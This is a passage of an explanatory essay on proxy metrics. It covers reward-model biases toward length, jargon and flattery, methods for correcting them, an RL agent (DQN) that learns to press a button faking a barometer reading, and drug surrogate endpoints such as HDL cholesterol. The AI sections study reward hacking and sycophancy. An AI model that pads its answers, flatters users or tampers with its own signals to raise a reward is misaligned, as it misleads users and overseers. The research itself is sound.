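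Suppose each useful fact takes about 20 words, and people prefer the answer with more facts. A reward model that only counts words will predict their choices very well. But once a language model is trained to maximize that reward, it can get the same reward by adding a new fact or by using 20 words to repeat an old one, and it can repeat old facts even when it has no new ones to add.

Gao and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but their experiment did not isolate length. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model's score as the goal and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. When they optimised answers for a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. With best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original ones. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β)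 and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Among the small models, larger ones had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a larger d.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type of Goodhart effect, in which answers move outside the range that the reward model learned from. Length can fail as a proxy in the same way if longer answers are better only up to the lengths people compared. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, trained models gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

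### Early measurements

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained language models on three sets of preferences, then compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. Lengths are in tokens (words or parts of words). Win rates are against the model before this training.

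| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People | Upvotes on technical answers | Generated automatically |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

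The 2% is a rough estimate because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as the answers before it. When a stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

An automatic judge decided the win rates and may have favoured long answers, but that doesn't fully explain why the length-only reward succeeded. On WebGPT, this reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the language model had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was 53%. Rewarding length may therefore have worked because the easiest remaining way to lengthen an answer also improved it.

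Automatic benchmarks had a similar weakness. On AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the reference model with itself, which gives a win rate of 50%. Its win rate against its ordinary answers rose to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

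They corrected for this with a regression that predicted each verdict from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction was and how much the answers differed in length. They then set the length difference to zero to get the corrected win rate. The same requests for detail or brevity now moved the rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

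The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could shorten a model's answers to questions it handled badly, and the regression would then attribute the poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

### Changing one feature at a time

More recently, researchers have changed one feature of an answer while trying to keep everything else the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any other changes the model tended to make would affect both. For each feature, they tested 100 pairs on four reward models and on three commercial language models acting as judges, and three people also judged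 each pair.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on about 40% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

Jargon fits the common-cause explanation well. People chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the reward models' training data when only one of the two answers contained it. When jargon was the main difference between the answers, people liked it less. Knowledgeable writers may use more jargon and give better answers, in which case jargon predicts quality without adding to it. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that people may also notice a feature more when little else differs.

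Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct one. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is wordy. An older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse when it was wordy, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer, apparently because their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length.

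All five reward models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Flattery also remains a problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took questions that contained a misconception and compared 64 answers that agreed with the user against 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers higher average scores on a significant share of the questions.

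Written principles don't necessarily prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma model when it followed the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages flattery, but the reward model still learned to reward it. Because the reward model gives separate weights to named qualities, the researchers could find the weight on flattery and penalise it. Its scores then depended much less on whether users said they liked the text they had asked about.

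### When people like the style

A preference for style can be reasonable. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models favored the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of these pairs. If readers find lists easier to use, a list is part of what makes the answer good. Singhal and colleagues likewise allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative.

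Even a real preference can be a poor target. AlpacaEval at first made no correction for length, because people had also tended to prefer longer answers. Developers then found ways to exploit the automatic judge that would probably not have worked on people. Someone who prefers 200 words to 100 may not want 1,000, and someone who likes a list in one answer may tire of lists in every answer. People compared single answers to single questions, so their judgments can't show how tastes change over a long conversation.

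Flattery is harder to judge. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often. These reward models undervalue flattery if the goal is to match people's choices, but those choices are only a proxy if the goal is accurate and useful advice. Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out this second gap, between what people choose and what they really want. Developers have to decide which preferences belong to the goal before they can say whether a reward model is biased. In mathematics, they can use correctness as a standard that doesn't depend on taste, but many questions have no such standard.

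### Two ways to retrain a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by adding artificial comparisons to the training data, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. For each feature, such as jargon, it works as follows:

1. Find pairs of answers in the original data where neither answer has the feature.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer that people rejected, adding the feature and changing as little else as possible.
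3. Add a new comparison, in which the answer that people chose beats the rewritten one.
4. Mix in some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and train the reward model further on the combined data.

The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with people on the test pairs.

| | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
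| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |
| Average of all five | −6.9 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The method failed for lists and flattery because the reward models had not valued these features more than people do. The answer with the feature loses in every new comparison, so the reward model learns that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. That lesson is appropriate for vagueness but not for lists. Developers also have to know which features to correct.

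Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid the need for such a list. Their method, Crome, starts from the causes of quality instead:

1. A language model names the attributes that should make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Each rewrite and its original form a new comparison, which the better version wins.
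3. The researchers take pairs of answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so they label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train the reward model on the original and new pairs together.

The ties train the reward model to ignore length and formatting when neither answer helps. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training penalty for a tied pair is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Srivastava and colleagues found that every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version without them.

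RewardBench checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of reward models that are built on Google's Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
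| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Crome also improved best-of-n sampling. When it and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and the other model's choice better 22% of the time, with the rest tied. Style may also influence GPT-4's ratings, so this is weaker evidence than the results on safety and reasoning.

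The gains are uneven. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of six combinations of base model and reward model type. Its accuracy also still dropped sharply when the wording changed. On reWordBench, which alters test questions and answers without changing their meaning, Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, training on changes to single attributes recovers the true causes of quality. One condition is that those causes do not affect the irrelevant features. This condition fails in Gao and colleagues' example, because informativeness makes answers longer. The tied pairs are meant to cover such cases, but the proof does not include those pairs. Crome also depends on a language model to identify what makes an answer good and to change one attribute without changing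 the others.

Fein and colleagues correct biases in a reward model without retraining it. They give it long and short versions of correct answers and average its internal activations for each kind. The difference between the averages is a direction that represents length. They remove the part of each activation along this direction before the model computes a score. The method reduced biases related to length and expressions of doubt without significantly lowering general accuracy, but flattery was too complex to remove this way.

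### When one correction leads to another bias

Reducing a reward model's preference for one feature can make training reinforce other features more strongly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty at three strengths, four times each.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
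| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but more confident and much less accurate, although multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training increased confidence instead of length, which is plausible because expressions of doubt add words and reward models score them lower. But some accuracy may have been lost simply because the penalty removed useful reasoning along with the padding.

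The usual tests can easily miss such effects because developers check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while the language model later produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a real improvement, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on the fixed set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

They also retested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all questions together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four best reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to one question, so what matters there is the correlation within each question, which the overall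 figure does not show.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. In five cases, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five was the method of Fein and colleagues, though it improved results with four of five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train or select answers, then checking the quality of those answers and any changes in length, confidence and flattery. This would reveal a shift to any bias being measured, but not to any other.

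### A dog and a barometer

Reward models learn from comparisons that people made before the language model was trained on the reward. Ashton's experiment with off-policy and on-policy programs shows how learning from a mix of old and new experience can mislead a program.

The programs played a dog in Scotland that must decide whether to wear a coat for its walk. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. Going out with one earns 4 in rain and loses 8 in sunshine. Waiting indoors loses a point each turn. The dog can see a barometer, which shows the air pressure correctly 90% of the time, and the pressure predicts the weather correctly 90% of the time. It can also use a turn to press a button that makes the barometer read high without affecting the weather.

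After a genuine high reading, there is an 82% chance of sunshine, so going out without a coat earns an average of 5.12 points. After the dog presses the button, sunshine is no more likely than rain, and going out without a coat earns an average of zero. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton trained each program ten times. In all ten runs, DQN, an off-policy program, learned to press the button whenever the reading was low, and it scored an average of 2.05 points. A2C, an on-policy program, waited in all ten runs and averaged 4.15. When Ashton added the actual pressure to the programs' input, DQN stopped pressing the button.

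Ashton attributes this to the way DQN stores past experiences and learns from random batches of them. The stored experiences include the barometer reading but not whether the dog had just pressed the button. Successful walks after genuine high readings therefore raise the value DQN gives to every high reading. Pressing the button guarantees a high reading, while waiting produces one only half the time, so DQN values pressing more than waiting.

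A2C learns from the results of its current strategy. If that strategy is to press the button, many of its high readings are false and the walks that follow go badly. The value of a high reading then falls, and so does the incentive to press the button. Ashton presents this explanation as a hypothesis and notes that the result might be specific to this simple task. A program that could remember its last action might also avoid the mistake.

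On-policy training, which developers often use for language models, doesn't give the models the same protection. A2C received data on the actual weather each time the dog went outside. A language model receives only the reward model's score, so if the reward model overvalues length, padding continues to earn a reward. To correct this, people would have to compare the newly trained model's answers, and developers would have to retrain the reward model on those comparisons.

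Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of training into k such rounds would raise the final quality score by βd log k, where β comes from their curve for reinforcement learning. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, so the estimate excludes any improvement from people rejecting padded answers and teaching the reward model not to value padding.

### The Watt governor

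*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, argues that developers who intend to optimise a metric should test whether improving it further will keep improving the goal, rather than whether the two are correlated. The answer depends on how the whole system responds.

The talk's example is the Watt governor, which adjusts the steam supply of an engine to match demand. The engine spins two weights on hinged arms. When the load increases, the engine slows down, the weights drop and a valve lets in more steam. A lighter load lets the engine speed up, which raises the weights and closes the valve a little.

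Training on a metric also uses feedback, since each change that raises the score makes similar changes more likely. This is useful as long as gains in the score match gains in the goal. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, they matched well at first but later stopped matching, although the reward model had not changed. A correlation measured on the original answers could not have shown when that would happen. Developers can detect it by having people judge the answers at several stages of training, and can stop when the score rises but the judgements no longer improve.

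## HDL cholesterol and how to test a link before rewarding it

Researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but a blood test can show within weeks whether it has changed patients' cholesterol. Many drug trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or clinical measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A regulator that approves drugs because they improve such a measure is rewarding companies for improving it, and a company can honestly develop a drug that improves the measure but does nothing for patients.

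HDL cholesterol looked like a good measure to improve. HDL (high-density lipoprotein) particles can carry cholesterol away from artery walls, whereas LDL (low-density lipoprotein) particles deposit it there, so doctors often call HDL cholesterol "good" and LDL cholesterol "bad". People with more HDL cholesterol also have fewer heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) reports 38% lower odds of a heart attack for each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol. In 2007, NEJM Journal Watch noted that low HDL was a risk factor even in patients whose LDL was already low because they took statins, the standard LDL-lowering drugs. In theory, raising HDL should have helped these patients, and there were enough of them to make a successful drug extremely profitable.

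But people with low HDL tend to differ from others in many ways. They are more often overweight or diabetic, which raises the risk of heart disease by itself. *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* also mentions that some blood fats vary more than others. Triglycerides, for example, rise and fall with meals, while HDL is fairly steady. A single blood test therefore measures triglycerides poorly, and if they contribute to heart disease, a statistical analysis may attribute some of their effect to HDL.

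### What happened when drugs raised HDL

Most of the drugs that companies tested block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including LDL. Blocking it raises HDL and usually lowers LDL. Niacin, a form of vitamin B3, also raises HDL and lowers LDL, but through other mechanisms. The table shows the results of one large randomised trial of each drug. Each trial had between 12,000 and 30,000 patients, and most of the patients also took statins. The last column shows the change in the rate of heart attacks and related events compared with patients who did not get the drug, with 95% confidence intervals.

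| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | +25% (+9 to +44) |
| Dalcetrapib | +30% | no change | +4% (−7 to +16) |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | +1% (−9 to +11) |
| Niacin | +14% | −16% | −4% (−10 to +3) |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −18% (all cholesterol outside HDL) | −9% (−15 to −3) |

Deaths from any cause were 58% more frequent among patients who took torcetrapib, and the trial, planned to last four and a half years, ended after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises in blood pressure died less often than those with smaller ones, although higher blood pressure had seemed the obvious explanation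 for the deaths. Deaths were more frequent among patients with the largest falls in potassium, a typical effect of aldosterone. Neither comparison was randomised, so patients who reacted differently to the drug may also have differed in other ways. The investigators never established the cause of the deaths, so other companies could blame torcetrapib itself and keep trying to raise HDL.

Dalcetrapib is a cleaner test of HDL because it did not change LDL. It raised HDL by 30%, or roughly one standard deviation. If the earlier link between HDL and events had been entirely causal, events should have fallen by about a third, but the trial rules out a fall of more than 7%. A defender of HDL could still say the drug was too weak.

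That defence was harder to make for evacetrapib, which more than doubled HDL and had shown no sign of torcetrapib's side effects in earlier tests. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues (2017) report that it also improved the blood's capacity to draw cholesterol out of cells, which was supposed to be how HDL protects arteries. Yet 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Deaths from any cause were slightly less frequent with the drug, but the researchers treated this finding as exploratory because the main result was negative.

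Evacetrapib also prevented fewer cardiovascular events than its effect on LDL predicted. In an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, Ray, who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, gives the rule of thumb that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL cuts the risk of these events by 22%. Evacetrapib left LDL about 30 mg/dL lower than placebo did, which should have prevented about 18% of events. The trial clearly rules out a benefit that large. One possible reason is that patients took the drug for only about two years, and the benefit of lower LDL builds up over time. Another is that CETP inhibitors may lower LDL cholesterol more than they lower the number of LDL particles, so a cholesterol test overstates their benefit. Either explanation could be right, but researchers proposed both after seeing the result.

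The rule fits the anacetrapib and niacin trials well. Anacetrapib lowered cholesterol outside HDL by 17 mg/dL, for which the rule predicts about 10% fewer events, and the trial showed 9% fewer. The drug also doubled HDL, but almost none of the benefit is left for that to explain. Doubling HDL raises it by more than three standard deviations, which by the old link alone should have prevented about three quarters of events, although few people naturally have HDL that high, so this estimate extends the link well beyond its usual range. For niacin's effect on LDL, the rule predicts 6% fewer events, and the trial showed 4% fewer, a difference from placebo that could be due to chance. Deaths were, if anything, more frequent with niacin.

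Anacetrapib's maker did not seek approval despite the benefit, according to European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure*. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for combining extended-release niacin with statins because the evidence no longer supported the idea that raising HDL with a drug would prevent heart attacks in patients taking statins.

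### Using genes as a natural experiment

Voight and colleagues tested the link between HDL and heart attacks without giving anyone a drug. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes one to each child, and chance decides which. People who inherit a variant that raises HDL therefore resemble the treated group in a randomised trial, and those who don't resemble the untreated group. This method is called Mendelian randomisation. Heart disease can lower someone's HDL, but it can't change the genes they were born with, so the goal cannot cause the metric here. The researchers proceeded as follows:

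1. They chose a variant of LIPG, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carried it. Carriers' HDL was 0.29 standard deviations higher on average, and they did not seem to differ in other risk factors.
2. They calculated how much protection carriers should have if the old link were causal. Each standard deviation of HDL goes with odds of a heart attack 0.62 times as high, so carriers' odds should be 0.62^0.29, or 0.87, times those of other people.
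3. They compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. Carriers' odds were 0.99 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), so the expected 13% reduction did not appear.
4. They repeated the test with a score that combined 14 common variants related only to HDL. A genetic increase of one standard deviation went with odds 0.93 times as high (0.68 to 1.26), compared with 0.62 for the ordinary link.
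5. They ran a similar test on LDL. A genetic increase of one standard deviation went with odds 2.13 times as high, even more than the 1.54 from ordinary comparisons, perhaps because genes affect LDL for a lifetime.

The LDL result makes the HDL result more convincing because it shows that the method can detect a real effect. Delavande and colleagues used similar reasoning at the British university, where a computer assigned timetables at random and the assigned timetable affected students' attendance.

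Mendelian randomisation rests on three assumptions. First, the genetic variant must change the marker, which researchers can check. Second, the variant must not share a common cause with the disease. This assumption can fail if, for example, one ethnic group has both more carriers and more heart disease for unrelated reasons. Third, the variant must affect the disease only through the marker. Researchers can look for other effects, but they can't prove there are none.

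Larger studies have since weakened the result for the LIPG variant. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* (2021) had almost six times as many cases, and carriers' odds of coronary disease were 0.90 times those of non-carriers (0.86 to 0.95). That is close to the protection Voight and colleagues had expected and within their margin of error. The third assumption also looks doubtful for this variant, because it does more than raise HDL. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* also links it to higher triglycerides, which would normally increase risk and so don't explain the lower odds.

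Voight and colleagues had concluded only that some genetic mechanisms that raise HDL do not seem to prevent heart attacks, and that raising HDL will not uniformly reduce risk. This is a better conclusion than "HDL does nothing" because the effect may depend on how HDL is raised. Slowing the breakdown of HDL may help, while blocking CETP may not. Similarly, a better timetable and a compulsory register can raise attendance by the same amount but have different effects on learning.

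Even a sound genetic result may not predict what a drug will do. Genetic studies strongly suggest that lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, causes heart disease. In the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), which included more than 8,300 patients, the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78%, but patients taking it had cardiovascular events just as soon as those on placebo. Ray still believes lipoprotein(a) is a cause, and suggests that treatment may need to last longer, start before people develop heart disease, or go to people with even higher levels. A gene acts from before birth, but most of these patients had already had years of damage before treatment.

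### Prentice's conditions

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions under which a surrogate endpoint can replace the real outcome in a trial. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. P(Y | S) is the probability of each outcome among patients with a given surrogate value.

1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | T) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).
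3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The fourth condition, the hardest to meet, requires treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value to do equally well, so that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect. In the hypothetical class of 100 students, the reward raised attendance, and before the reward, attendance predicted who passed. But the reward did not change the overall pass rate, so the second condition fails. The fourth fails too, because 80% of students who attended passed without the reward and only 64% passed with it.

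Checking these conditions requires a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A good result for one treatment also may not apply to another, even if the two work in similar ways. Torcetrapib and anacetrapib both block CETP, but torcetrapib increased heart attacks while anacetrapib reduced them. The fourth condition also has a technical weakness, because a trial randomizes who gets the treatment but not who ends up with a given surrogate value. For example, people who attend with a reward and people who attend without one are not equally motivated.

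### When a better marker means a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a marker that predicts survival and still kill people. Suppose higher values of the marker predict better survival, and researchers give a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high marker | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 25 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Patients with a low marker | 500 | 200 |
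| Deaths among them | 75 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
| All deaths | 100 | 120 |

In both groups, patients with a high marker are less likely to die, and the drug gives 300 more patients a high marker. Judging by the placebo group's death rates, the drug should cut deaths from 100 to 70. Instead, 120 patients die, because the drug also raises everyone's risk of death by five percentage points in a way the marker doesn't reflect. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can happen even if the marker protects people, in which case raising it prevents 30 deaths while the side effect causes 50.

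The paradox can occur without a side effect. A drug might raise the marker in 300 patients for whom the marker makes no difference and lower it in 100 whose survival depends on it. The average marker level would improve, but more patients would die.

Something similar happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide because these drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised those whose extra beats had largely disappeared. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

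The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in all of these patients, so a weak effect on the marker can't explain the result. Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs also slow the heart's electrical signals, which can set off a fatal rhythm, especially when part of the heart is short of blood. A doctor who prescribed them without a comparison group would probably have been satisfied with them, because the extra beats vanished and more than nine in ten patients survived.

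### LDL cholesterol as a better surrogate

The evidence for lowering LDL is much stronger than the evidence for raising HDL. Ray points out in Campbell's interview that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. A helpful side effect might explain one drug's success, but drugs that work in five different ways are unlikely to all have one. Genetic studies support the same conclusion as the trials. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reported in late November that inclisiran, another LDL-lowering drug, reduced events in people who already had cardiovascular disease and were taking standard treatment.

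Given this record, regulators can reasonably approve some drugs on LDL alone, so that patients don't wait years for a trial that will probably succeed. In July 2026, American regulators approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL by more than half, before its maker had any results on heart attacks. But evidence that a marker causes disease can't rule out harmful side effects from a new drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and still increased deaths.

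European regulators have approved a CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, on this basis. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) describes the benefit as lower LDL and doesn't mention HDL. Used alone, the drug lowered LDL by about 32% compared with placebo in one trial, according to European Biotechnology. High blood pressure is among its most common side effects, which deserves attention because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure.

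No one yet knows whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks. In an earlier trial, BROADWAY, patients who took it had 21% fewer cardiovascular events, according to Quartr's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Company (NAMS) Guggenheim Securities Emerging Outlook* (2026). NewAmsterdam's shares rose by about a third on the news, BioPharma Dive reported. But BROADWAY lasted only a year and was designed to measure LDL, and it recorded so few events that chance could explain the difference. The proper test is PREVAIL, which has more than 9,500 patients (ConsultantLive). The company expects interim results in the first quarter of 2027, and the trial could run until the end of that year, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*.

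The European Commission made its approval conditional on a further study that includes the final PREVAIL results (secwatch.observer, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide*, 2026). This is a sensible compromise because the company is rewarded for the metric now but still has to measure the goal. If PREVAIL succeeds, it won't show that raising HDL helps, because obicetrapib changes both LDL and HDL cholesterol.

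### Manheim's remedies

Drug regulators can require a trial, whereas schools and employers usually introduce a reward without one. Manheim suggests several precautions that cost less, starting with a theory of change, which is a written chain of the steps by which the rewarded action should produce the goal. People can use the chain to see what to check, but it doesn't prove that any step works. The theory behind evacetrapib was detailed and plausible, and the drug achieved every step except the last.

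He also recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could exploit a metric before the metric is adopted. They can then change the metric or attach conditions to the reward. He warns against attaching too many conditions. If a school measures teachers' classroom hours, teachers may skimp on preparing lessons. The school could require set hours of preparation, but teachers would then lose the freedom to choose whatever helps their pupils most.

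Using several metrics makes it harder to neglect part of the goal. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing, and even rough measures of those subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them. But several metrics offer little protection if they share a weakness. Adding tests in more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on all of them, and the extra tests use up lesson time.

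A designer can also limit how much anyone gains from raising the metric, for example by paying a fixed bonus at a target instead of paying for every sale. In Baker's model, a weaker reward was often better. But people may stop at the target, or treat a limit as a target. Manheim cites the limit on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to record those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may have worked more than before.

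Because behaviour changes, he advises setting dates in advance to review the metric and watching for signs of trouble that it leaves out. For example, a firm that pays for sales could track whether customers come back. If the reward would distort behaviour more than it helps, the best choice may be to stop rewarding the metric or not to measure at all.

### Testing an attendance reward

Suppose a university wants to give students a few extra marks for attending at least 80% of their classes. It could apply these precautions in order, starting with the theory of change. For the plan to work, absent students must start coming because of the marks. They must pay attention, learn something in class that they wouldn't learn at home, and not give up anything more useful to be there. Writing this down takes an afternoon and may give the university enough reason to drop the plan, for instance if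 the lecturers already put everything online. But it can't show how large any effect is, and it will omit any step that nobody thought of.

Next, staff and a few students list the ways attendance could rise without more learning. A friend could sign the register, or students could sign it and leave. They could sleep, do other work in class, or attend during time they would have spent on private study or another course. Some of these problems have easy remedies. For example, a short quiz at the end of class would discourage students from leaving early and give the university a second metric. But the quiz takes up teaching time, and both metrics fail if friends can also take the quiz for absent students. The list also misses any trick that students invent later.

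The university then offers the reward in a random half of classes. It should randomise whole classes rather than individual students, because classmates would talk about who gets the marks. It should also compare all students in the rewarded classes with all students in the others, including those who never came, because the reward changes who attends.

This step requires a large trial. Suppose each class has 25 students and a tenth of the variance in results comes from differences between classes. With 20 classes, the standard error would be about 0.16 standard deviations, and the university could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.46 or more, much larger than most attendance rules have produced. To detect an effect of 0.1, it would need more than 400 classes. Adjusting for students' earlier grades might halve that number. Many universities would have to run the trial over several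 years or with other universities, and a small trial that finds "no significant effect" would be largely inconclusive.

A trial also may not show what happens when every course offers the reward, because students can then no longer make time for one course by neglecting the others.

Someone outside the course should measure learning with a separate exam, because final grades would include the marks for attendance. The lecturers shouldn't see the questions beforehand, so that they can't give hints in class. The university should also test absent students and look at results in other courses. This would take money and exam time, and the exam would still miss what it doesn't test, such as curiosity or whether students remember the material a year later. Recording study time and what students do in class would give the university a better chance of finding out which step failed.

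It should decide beforehand what result would justify keeping the reward. Otherwise, the people who proposed the reward will see higher attendance as success, just as the hospitals with the four-hour deadline saw higher scores as success.

If the reward works, the university should repeat the check after a year or two. It could leave a few randomly chosen classes without the reward each year and give all classes the same exam. Students in the unrewarded classes may miss out on a real benefit, and some will call this unfair. With so few classes to compare, the university would detect a large decline in the reward's effect but probably not a gradual one. It would also miss any harm that appears only after the reward ends, as may have happened in Ahmedabad, unless it follows students for longer.

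Manheim says the effort should match the stakes. A rule that takes hundreds of hours of students' time, like the Dutch one, deserves a proper trial before a university adopts it. A teacher with one class can't run such a trial, but can still write down the steps, ask students how they would get around the rule, and keep the reward small.

If the reward fails the test, the university can still keep the register. Manheim suggests using measurements as feedback, and a record of absences could help a tutor notice who has stopped coming and ask why. But a measurement meant for feedback may later be used for something else. Manheim describes a phonics check in British schools that its developers had tested as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties. It was soon used to judge teachers and schools, which gave them a reason to raise the scores.
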